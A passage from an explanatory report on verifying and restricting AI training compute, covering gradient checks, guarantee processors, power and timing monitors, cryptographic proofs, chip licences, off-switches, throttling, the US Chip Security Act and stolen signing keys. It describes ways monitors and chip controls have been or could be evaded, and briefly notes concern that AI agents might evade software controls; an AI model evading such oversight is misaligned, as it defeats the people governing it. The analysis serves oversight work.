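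In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) obtained a tighter test by comparing gradients instead of weights. They repeated honest training on ten GPUs and recorded how far the gradients differed. They kept the whole distribution of differences because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. With fixed settings, the test rejected under 0.5% of honest work. It caught every case they tried of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered data. They also tried an attack in which the attacker knew the test's limits and kept the changes within them, but those changes were too small to alter the model's behaviour as intended. The same attack defeated an older test that compares weights.

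Checking added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. The provider had to save the training state only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving it at every step. But Su and colleagues designed the system for a customer who hires a provider to adapt a model and publishes the model, data and settings beforehand. The system also relies on the provider losing a deposit if it cheats, which might not deter a state.

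### A second processor on the data path

Transcripts depend on firmware inside the accelerator, so the verifier has to trust the accelerator's manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne try to avoid relying on that trust by using the guarantee processor, which shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator. The processor's open design would let outsiders audit it. In the strongest version of their proposal, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through a component called the *interlock*, which the guarantee processor can read.

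The guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, recomputing a random part of the result of each operation the developer declares. The large matrix multiplication in the earlier training example takes 1.1 trillion operations and produces 134 million numbers. Each number is a sum of 4,096 products, so recomputing 100 of them takes only about 820,000 operations. If a tenth of the numbers were wrong, this check would almost certainly find an error. It would work with any kernel, signed or unsigned.

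However, the guarantee processor needs the inputs and outputs of each operation, and many of these never leave the accelerator, so it would have to read them from the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify these reads, and that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from making them.

The volume of declarations could also be a problem. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that describing each kernel takes one kilobyte. But the kernels in the Huawei training trace averaged 0.2 milliseconds. At that length, each accelerator would run about 5,000 kernels and produce about 5 megabytes of declarations per second. The guarantee processors would then have to check most declarations locally and share only summaries.

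Petrie and Aarne describe in detail a rule that limits the number of operations used to produce a model. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to its data. When it sends data to another accelerator, it sends the log too, and the receiving interlock compares the two logs and keeps the higher figure for each entry.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks kept only running totals, A's interlock would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting A's operations twice. With a separate entry for each accelerator, the log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

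A developer could try to reset the operation count by saving a half-trained model elsewhere and reloading it as "data". The interlock would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or had recorded its hash some months earlier. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

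The scheme combines the counts reliably, but each accelerator's own count is harder to secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking it from performance counters, the kernels' code or power use. Performance counters are part of the accelerator, so using them means trusting the accelerator after all, and power use gives only a rough figure.

### Comparing supply current with declared work

The current-based method that Kimpson tested in November 2026 can check a developer's declaration that a chip only answers users' questions. It learns what the declared work looks like on that particular chip and flags everything else, so unlike the classifiers described earlier, it needs no examples of training.

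Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Software calculated 25 features of the current in each five-second window and scored how unusual they were. The threshold was the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of recordings of declared work. The alarm went off when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

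The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would give an inspector watching 1,000 GPUs more than 100 false alarms an hour. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the rate in a busy data centre could be quite different.

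The verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chip, so the operator has a chance to cheat. If the recordings leave out some declared work, the alarm sounds almost constantly, which the verifier will notice. But the method can fail without any sign if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm's threshold hid one training run completely. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the alarm regularly with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

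The recordings also have to span several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single run, the method flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

This approach suits chips that should not be training at all. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the recordings that defined normal work, the method entirely missed another fine-tuning run. A developer that declares one training run could probably hide a similar, forbidden one in the same way.

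### Timing and memory probes

Monfared and colleagues (February 2026) studied what a verifier could learn without trusting the host or the GPU and without attaching a probe. The verifier sends the GPU a problem and times the answer, which arrives late if the GPU is secretly busy. They tried four kinds of problem:

- **A hash puzzle.** The GPU tries many inputs until one gives a hash below a target, which occupies its threads and memory.
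- **A multiplication of random matrices.** This competes with AI work for the GPU's matrix units.
- **A long chain of squarings.** Each needs the previous result, so the GPU cannot finish a chain sooner by dividing it among threads.
- **A memory test.** The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a hash that depends on the data and a fresh random number.

Running a language model at the same time slowed the answers on both an H100 and an older T4, and larger models generally slowed them more. The memory test gave the clearest results. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes of random data on the H100 and sent requests at unpredictable times. Moving the data to the host's memory delayed answers by over 350 milliseconds. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters caused the same kind of delay, because the model and the random data did not fit on the GPU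 together.

The memory test barely slowed other work, but it takes up most of the GPU's memory. This is acceptable for a chip the owner has declared idle but impractical for one in normal use. The other three tests leave more memory free but use extra power and slow down the GPU's other work.

Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no error rates, so an inspector could not yet use these tests to accuse anyone. A late answer shows only that something is using the GPU. An owner with a spare GPU of the same model could also use it to answer the verifier's requests while using the declared GPU for training.

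### What cryptographic proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer performed a computation correctly, without revealing the data or weights and without relying on trusted hardware. The developer commits to the data and weights, then software expresses the training step as equations in whole-number arithmetic and proves that they all hold. Forging a proof is computationally infeasible, and checking one often takes only seconds.

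Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a November survey, reports that proving one step of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 10,000 such steps would need 14 to 29 days of proving.

The proof is slow partly because AI chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs use whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. It must also account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one step required about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software had to handle one layer at a time to fit the work on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

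If proving a full training run took 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, a run that used 1,000 GPUs for a month would need a million GPU-months of proving. Rerunning 1% of its segments would take about ten GPU-months, but would give only statistical evidence about the whole run.

Proofs of inference are becoming much faster. An early system needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100. A developer could also prove that a finished model reaches a certain score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation needed for that proof does not depend on the length of the training run, but the proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

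### Chips that the verifier does not know about

A developer could still train a forbidden model on chips that it never declared. The table shows how this affects each method.

| Method | Does it need new chips? | What does the verifier learn? | Can undeclared chips defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with logged weights | Perhaps not, but it needs new firmware | Only hashes and test results, if the reruns take place in a trusted cluster | Yes, unless inspectors find the chips |
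| Guarantee processor | It needs new hardware, which could be an add-on | A signed statement that the run met the rule | Yes, if the whole run takes place elsewhere |
| Supply current | No, only a probe for each GPU | The current over time, and whether it fits the declared work | Yes |
| Timing and memory probes | No | How quickly the GPU answers | Yes, and they can also answer on behalf of a declared GPU |
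| Cryptographic proofs | No | Only the claim that the developer proves | Yes, because a proof covers one computation and not the owner's other chips |

Shavit's scheme includes a directory of chips. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its owner, and inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm that the owner still had them, that nobody had tampered with them, and that their logged weights matched a declared run.

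The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the share of chips in the hidden run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses 4,030 of them for a year to perform 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations beyond a legal threshold. If each chip logs its weights every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will log them at least once in any 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.0403 × 0.95 = 3.8% chance of containing evidence of the run, and 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding some. For a run the size of GPT-3, which is about 400 times smaller, Shavit estimates that 24,300 inspections a year would be needed.

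This calculation covers only chips that are in the directory and run the logging firmware. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Some newer chips would also need exemptions because they do other work, such as climate modelling, that the firmware could not reliably distinguish from training. A developer can hide a larger training run when more computing power remains outside the scheme.

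## Restricting what a chip will do through firmware and licences

A chip could also limit what any program can do. For example, it could run slowly without a current licence, or block fast connections to chips outside an approved group. These limits would apply no matter who wrote the kernels or whether a JIT compiler had just produced them. Chip vendors have sold restricted hardware for years, mostly to charge some customers more than others, and their experience gives some idea of how long such restrictions last.

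### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming cards faster than shops could stock them. In response, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 that February with a driver that tried to detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. It also announced a separate line of cards for miners.

An Ethereum miner picked a number, combined it with data from a proposed block of transactions, and computed a hash with Ethash. If the hash fell below a target, the miner earned a reward; otherwise, the miner tried another number. Each attempt required 64 reads of 128 bytes from scattered places in a dataset of more than four gigabytes, or 8,192 bytes in all. The RTX 3060 can read about 360 gigabytes per second, so it could make at most about 44 million attempts per second.

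NVIDIA said the driver detected specific attributes of the mining algorithm, but the company did not publish them. Memory traffic is a likely candidate because mining, unlike most games, fills the memory connection with small, scattered reads for hours while the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

Owners could have removed a limit that existed only in the driver, so NVIDIA had the driver, the chip and the card's firmware perform what it called a secure handshake. The card accepted only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so owners could not install a version without the limit. They also could not go back to an older driver, because none supported the new card.

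In March 2021, about three weeks after the launch, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver containing internal code that lifted the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The handshake gave no protection because the driver was genuine. From May, NVIDIA shipped RTX 3060 cards that needed a newer driver. It also extended the limit to more expensive models under the label "Lite Hash Rate".

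The second version lasted longer, holding fully for about three months and partly for a year. By August 2021, one mining program had recovered about 70% of the full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and users found that NVIDIA's October driver no longer applied the limit. The people trying to defeat the limit were private miners with a direct financial motive, and once one programmer had succeeded, every other miner could download the result.

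### Other restrictions on sale today

NVIDIA also limits how many videos its consumer cards can encode at once, while most of its professional cards have no such limit. It raised the limit from three to five in 2023 and to eight in 2024. The driver enforces the limit, and modified drivers that remove it have circulated for years.

NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, needs a licence from a server. Without one, a virtual GPU works normally for 20 minutes and then slows down in stages. In 2021, hobbyists published a tool that enabled this software on consumer cards that NVIDIA had excluded. The tool worked on cards up to the Turing generation but not on the next generation, Ampere, which relies more on hardware to divide the GPU.

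Double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic is important for scientific simulation. An H100 runs it at half its 32-bit speed, but recent GeForce cards run it at only one sixty-fourth. Most consumer chips lack the extra 64-bit arithmetic units, so software cannot switch them on. Software can still emulate double precision with lower-precision numbers, but this takes more operations.

The chips that NVIDIA designed for China after the US export rules of October 2022 are the closest precedent for governing AI. The A800 was an A100 whose links to other GPUs ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. NVIDIA said nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, and there is no well-known case of anyone doing so. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Even with the restriction, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its advanced V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by writing software that made better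 use of the slower links. The US government had already extended the export rules to both chips in October 2023.

Intel has sold processor features by licence through Intel On Demand, introduced with its 2023 server processors. A customer buys a signed file, and the processor checks the signature before turning on extra circuits that are already on the chip. The weakest restriction is a clause in NVIDIA's GeForce driver licence, which nothing on the card enforces. Added in 2017, it forbids using the driver in data centres, except for blockchain work.

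| Restriction | Where it acts | How long it held | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limit, first version | Driver, with signed firmware | Three weeks | Miners |
| Mining limit, later version | Driver, with signed firmware | Three months fully, a year in part | Miners |
| Video-encoding sessions | Driver | Still in force, but modified drivers remove it | Home users and small businesses |
| Virtual-GPU licences | Driver and licence server, with more in hardware since Ampere | Still in force; hobbyists got around the exclusion of older consumer cards | Mostly companies |
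| Slow double precision | Silicon, in most consumer chips | Indefinitely, apart from slower imitation | Everyone |
| Export versions (A800, H800) | The chip; NVIDIA has not said whether in silicon or by a permanent setting | About a year, until the rules changed | Chinese AI companies |
| Intel On Demand | Silicon and firmware | No widely reported defeat | Companies that buy servers |
| Data-centre clause | Contract | Since 2017 | Companies that NVIDIA could sue or stop supplying |

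The restrictions in silicon lasted longest, but the table does not fully separate how strong a restriction was from how much people wanted to break it. A company that buys Intel servers would risk its support contract and gain little by stealing a feature. The mining limit is the best test of a restriction against determined opponents, and it failed within about a year. Buyers of the A800 and H800 were also capable and strongly motivated, but they could reach their goal without restoring the missing bandwidth.

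### Why mining was easier to recognise than training

Miners could not change their algorithm, because the Ethereum network accepted only Ethash results. Every attempt required the same 64 reads, so NVIDIA needed to recognise only one pattern. AI developers, by contrast, can choose their model's design, number format and batch size, and can rewrite their kernels whenever they like. Training also shares most of its arithmetic with inference, and the classifiers described earlier sometimes mistake other work for training. A chip that halved its speed at every such mistake would slow the work of many honest users.

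The mining limit also had an easier goal, which was to deter miners from buying the card. If a card earned $6 a day from mining and used $1 of electricity whether or not it was slowed, halving its speed would cut the daily profit from $5 to $2 and make it a much worse purchase. An AI developer who wants a particular model can still get it by running slowed chips for twice as long or buying twice as many.

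Most proposals for AI therefore restrict the total amount of computation, the connections between chips or the speed of the whole chip, so that the chip does not have to recognise training. Someone outside the chip decides when the restriction should apply.

### Licences that run out

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, proposed *offline licensing* in 2024. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a GPU whose licence expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. The paper likens the scheme to Intel On Demand. The licence could also cap the counts that an H100 already keeps, such as the number of arithmetic operations.

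At full speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last at least 11.6 days, after which the owner would need another signed licence. "Offline" means the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer, since the owner can deliver the licence as a file.

Chips limited to 1% of their full speed are still useful to someone who has enough of them. In principle, 100,000 unlicensed H100s would do as much work as 1,000 licensed ones. At 40% of their reduced peak speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The electricity and buildings would be a waste for most companies, but a state might accept the cost.

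The existing counters are also a weak basis for a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that firmware interfaces can access them and that NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering.

Petrie and Aarne suggest changing the firmware of existing accelerators so that they need occasional permission, in the form of a licence, from the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer could make renewal depend on auditors receiving evidence, of the kind discussed earlier, that the chip's recent workloads followed the rules. The chip would not have to check its own workload, and a developer who refused to provide evidence would lose the use of the chip when the licence ran out.

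### Fixed sets of chips

The same RAND researchers proposed *fixed sets*, in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips. Someone could still use a group for inference or a small training run, but could not easily join many groups to train a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related idea from a US government request for comment, to limit connections outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

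Suppose two groups are training one model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients is 16 gigabytes. Sending it takes 16 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 0.02 seconds over the H100's fastest links. Developers normally exchange gradients at every training step, so the slow connection would leave the chips idle most of the time.

But developers can exchange updates less often. If the two groups trained separately for 100 steps between exchanges, the average delay would fall to 0.16 seconds per step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already used low-communication methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It finds no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without harming scientific computing. DeepSeek's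 success with the H800 is another reason to doubt that a bandwidth limit would stay effective for long, though the H800's links were 400 times faster than this proposal would allow.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI training that combines fixed sets, offline licensing and a cap on total operations. It also proposes a register of chips and controls on production, and acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy. Combining mechanisms would help against a developer who evades one of them, but most of the technical ones still depend on the chip enforcing its own limit.

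### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

A licence check in one place gives an attacker one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small *security blocks* on each chip. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and keeps its own allowance of operations:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the function does not work.
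2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the owner returns it.
4. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops again.

The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a stolen chip in a shielded building. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would still be about 1 in 10²⁵.

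The circuits would be small. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The large number of blocks makes this design harder to defeat, because an attacker has to disable most or all of them without damaging the functions they control. If an attacker could physically alter one block safely 99.9% of the time, the chance of altering all 10,000 without a mistake would be about 1 in 22,000, and the attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. The mining limit had no comparable protection, since one piece of software could bypass it on every card of the same model.

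The calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they all contained the same design fault, or if someone broke the signature algorithm, one discovery could unlock every chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block. One type would store 10,000 secret bits instead of using a signature algorithm, and the authority would prove its identity by revealing 50 of them, chosen at random each time. After 100 monthly licences, an attacker would know at most half the bits, so they would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay between attempts, trying all combinations would take about a year.

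Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret, well-funded private project from using 10,000 or more chips. Withstanding a state that has the chips in its own laboratories is a more ambitious goal. A long network failure would also stop honest users' work, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and a backup method of delivery, such as satellite links or storage devices.

The authority would also have to sign about 230,000 licences per second to issue two a day for each of 10 billion blocks, unless it found a way to approve many blocks at once. The licences would control only whether the chip works. They contain nothing about kernels, so a licensed owner could use the allowance on any program.

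### Slowing a chip while it runs

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents a way to slow AI work by degrees, which is a less drastic response than an off-switch to a suspicion that may be wrong. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani's team at Princeton simulated an A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran matrix multiplications from language models. The team put the restriction in hardware that no software can reach, partly out of concern that AI agents might evade software controls.

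They tested the two stages of inference separately. In the first, called *prefill*, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which requires large multiplications. In the second, *decode*, it generates one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The table shows how much inference slowed when they cut each resource to one-eighth or, for latency, made the delay eight times longer. The level-2 (L2) cache is a fast memory that all the compute units share. The last column counts added flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

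| What they restricted | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate of replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to the small memory inside each compute unit | 63% | 17% | None |

An operator could therefore slow one stage and leave the other almost unaffected. Slowing the chip's clocks also worked, but affected both stages. Performance settled within about 5,000 clock cycles when the team restricted the memory inside the compute units, and within about 80,000 when they shrank the cache. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error.

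Ma and Forzani tested only inference. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications, so the restrictions that slowed prefill would probably slow training too, but the size of the effect is unknown. Scientific programs with similar multiplications might also slow down. The simulated kernels suited an unrestricted chip, so a developer who expected a smaller cache could rewrite them to use less of it and recover some of the speed.

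Even a full 80% performance loss from throttling is milder than the 99% loss under RAND's offline licensing. Five throttled chips could replace one normal chip, whereas it would take 100 chips under offline licensing. Throttling is therefore better suited to buying time for an investigation than to making stolen chips useless.

The design also does not specify what would trigger the slowdown. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip, which would need advances in understanding AI models, or a signed command from an outside authority. The chip's owner could block such a command, a problem Petrie also warns of with off-switches. Restricting the owner would require a chip that starts in its slow state and speeds up only when it receives a licence.

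### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that restrictions built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to matter for frontier AI, counting from when manufacturers start work on them. Changing all the leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. After the new chips went on sale, the older ones would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

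The first period is a rough guess, because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The second assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slowed, older chips would make up a larger share of the total and remain useful for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites another estimate, of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

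Under either estimate, the older chips would still work. A developer with enough of them could train a model as capable as the frontier models of a few years earlier, which may be all that a rule about dangerous capabilities is meant to prevent.

Firmware could reach existing chips much sooner, but the manufacturer would have to write and sign it, and owners would have to install it. Owners who wanted to avoid the restriction could keep the old version. A vendor could make new drivers depend on the new firmware, as NVIDIA did with later RTX 3060 cards and its newer driver, but this would not affect a cluster whose existing software worked. Firmware is also more exposed to physical attacks than circuits spread across the chip, because an attacker can concentrate on the moment the chip checks the signature. Petrie and Aarne consider a third option, adding separate hardware to finished accelerators.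 This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but the hardware would be easier for an attacker to detach.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which was close to passing the US Congress in December 2026, is meant to detect the diversion of exported AI chips and would require none of these restrictions. The version in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism on exported chips that shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern".

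The mechanism could be quite low-tech. The amendment's list includes inspections, statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and "ping" checks of a chip's location. In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

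A chip in the right location would pass these checks whether it was simulating the weather or training a forbidden model. The amendment also says it does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, where many frontier models are trained.

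Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported that Representative Bill Foster, later a co-sponsor of the Act, planned a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version of the Act that postponed decisions on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. Under the June 2026 amendment, the department would still study ways to prevent unauthorised use. Its first report would be due two years after the Act becomes law, and the department could then require stronger mechanisms.

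The bill has had broad support since its introduction in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, for ten extra staff.

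The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

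On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the full bill within days. Congress had yet to vote on the bill. The same week, NVIDIA announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

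Critics doubt that the Act would catch a careful smuggler. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which give the department up to a year to introduce the first requirements.

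Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Depending on the details, this could make something like RAND's offline licensing a legal requirement. The government would then decide who may run a chip, but would need a separate rule to decide which code the chip may run.

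## Holding the signing key

Signed kernels, signed firmware and operating licences all depend on someone keeping private keys secret. A private key is a short string of data, and anyone who copies it can produce signatures that no chip can distinguish from genuine ones.

A signing authority for accelerators would probably hold several keys. It would use a *root key* only to sign certificates for its working keys, and the chip would contain the public half of that root key. The authority would use the working keys to sign kernels, firmware or licences from day to day. It would also keep a list of revoked code and a record of everything it had signed.

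Using a signing key rarely requires having a copy of it. A build system or licensing server requests signatures automatically, so an intruder who controls it can get their own code signed. Managers or a court can also order staff to sign something.

The consequences depend on what goes wrong:

- **Theft.** A thief could approve forbidden kernels, issue unlimited licences or sign firmware that reports false measurements.
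- **Misuse.** A dishonest employee or a deceived reviewer could sign a harmful program while the key itself stayed secret.
- **Withholding.** If the authority stopped signing, users could not load new kernels, and chips that need licences would eventually stop. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of a licensing key would disable the chips permanently.

A stolen signing key could also defeat an otherwise robust chip. Petrie's off-switch has thousands of separate blocks so that an attacker must disable each one, but every block would accept licences signed with the stolen key.

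### Four failures

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. The group demanded, among other things, that NVIDIA remove the mining limit from its graphics cards. NVIDIA said it became aware of the intrusion on 23 February, and the group began publishing stolen files within days. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported in *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022) that the group had taken employee passwords and confidential company information.

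The files included two certificates, with their private keys, for signing Windows software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows accepts expired certificates for drivers, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*. The first malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak. Windows treats certificates issued before 29 July 2015 differently, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

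The misuse continued after the certificates were revoked. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver, signed with one of the revoked certificates, that surfaced in September 2022, more than six months after the leak. The driver was meant to shut down security software before a ransomware attack. Sophos linked it to the gang behind Cuba ransomware, which the FBI and CISA warned about that December in *#StopRansomware* (2022).

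The same attackers also got signatures without stealing a key. Sophos found 11 related drivers, seven of which had genuine signatures from Microsoft's programme for approving hardware drivers. A regulator that reviewed thousands of kernels could be deceived in the same way.

The NVIDIA certificates were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the key for GPU firmware. The computer maker MSI suffered a more serious loss in 2023, when attackers stole firmware keys. MSI disclosed the intrusion in April, and the attackers published its files in May. In those files, Binarly, a firmware security company, found image-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks a computer's first firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has burned into fuses. MSI could not change those fuses on computers it had already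 sold, so it could not revoke their Boot Guard keys.

An attacker with MSI's keys still has to get malicious firmware onto somebody's computer. This gives ordinary customers some protection, but it would not help a regulator trying to restrict an accelerator's owner, who can install whatever firmware the chip accepts.

The Microsoft theft came to light in June 2023, when the US State Department noticed unusual access to its email. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China were using a signing key from 2016 to forge tokens, the signed data that tells a server who has logged in. The forgeries had begun by mid-May. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later found that they had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft never established how or when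 the hackers got the key. It had stopped regularly replacing its consumer keys in 2021, so the key was still valid long after Microsoft should have retired it.

Revocation worked here. Microsoft had blocked the forged tokens and replaced the key by early July, less than three weeks after the State Department's report. Microsoft ran the servers that checked the signatures, so customers didn't have to install an update.

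In July 2024, Binarly reported that many manufacturers had shipped computers with sample *platform keys* from the firmware supplier AMI, even though AMI had labelled them "DO NOT TRUST". A platform key controls the list of signers that a computer accepts at start-up. Binarly found the sample keys in nearly 900 products, in firmware dating from 2012 to 2024. Someone had posted one of the private keys in a public code repository in 2022. Each manufacturer had to issue a firmware update with a new key, and computers whose owners did not install it remained exposed.

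A chip in its owner's data centre is closer to the MSI and test-key cases than to the Microsoft case. The authority can stop using a stolen key within minutes, but every chip will keep accepting code signed with that key until it receives data revoking the key, and the owner may prefer that it never does.

### When a government gives the order

A government may not need to steal a key if it can compel the holder to use it. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted software that removed this limit and the delays between guesses, but the phone would run it only if Apple signed it.

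The order allowed Apple to tie the software to that one phone. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers and that other courts would soon make similar demands. In a March filing, the Justice Department said it might ask for Apple's source code and signing key instead. Later that month, the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether a government could compel such a signature.

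China raised the opposite concern with NVIDIA. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

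NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit any such mechanism. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

NVIDIA's reply was about its existing chips. A government could still order the company to sign restrictive firmware one day. NVIDIA has the technical means to comply, since the mining limit relied on firmware it had signed.

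### The case for hardware controls and the case against

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that rival states need some way to check each other's AI development but are unlikely to find an inspector they all trust. Chips with guarantee processors could fill that role, because every side could examine the open design. The paper also proposes making enforcement optional, so an owner could use the hardware only to prove claims about its work.

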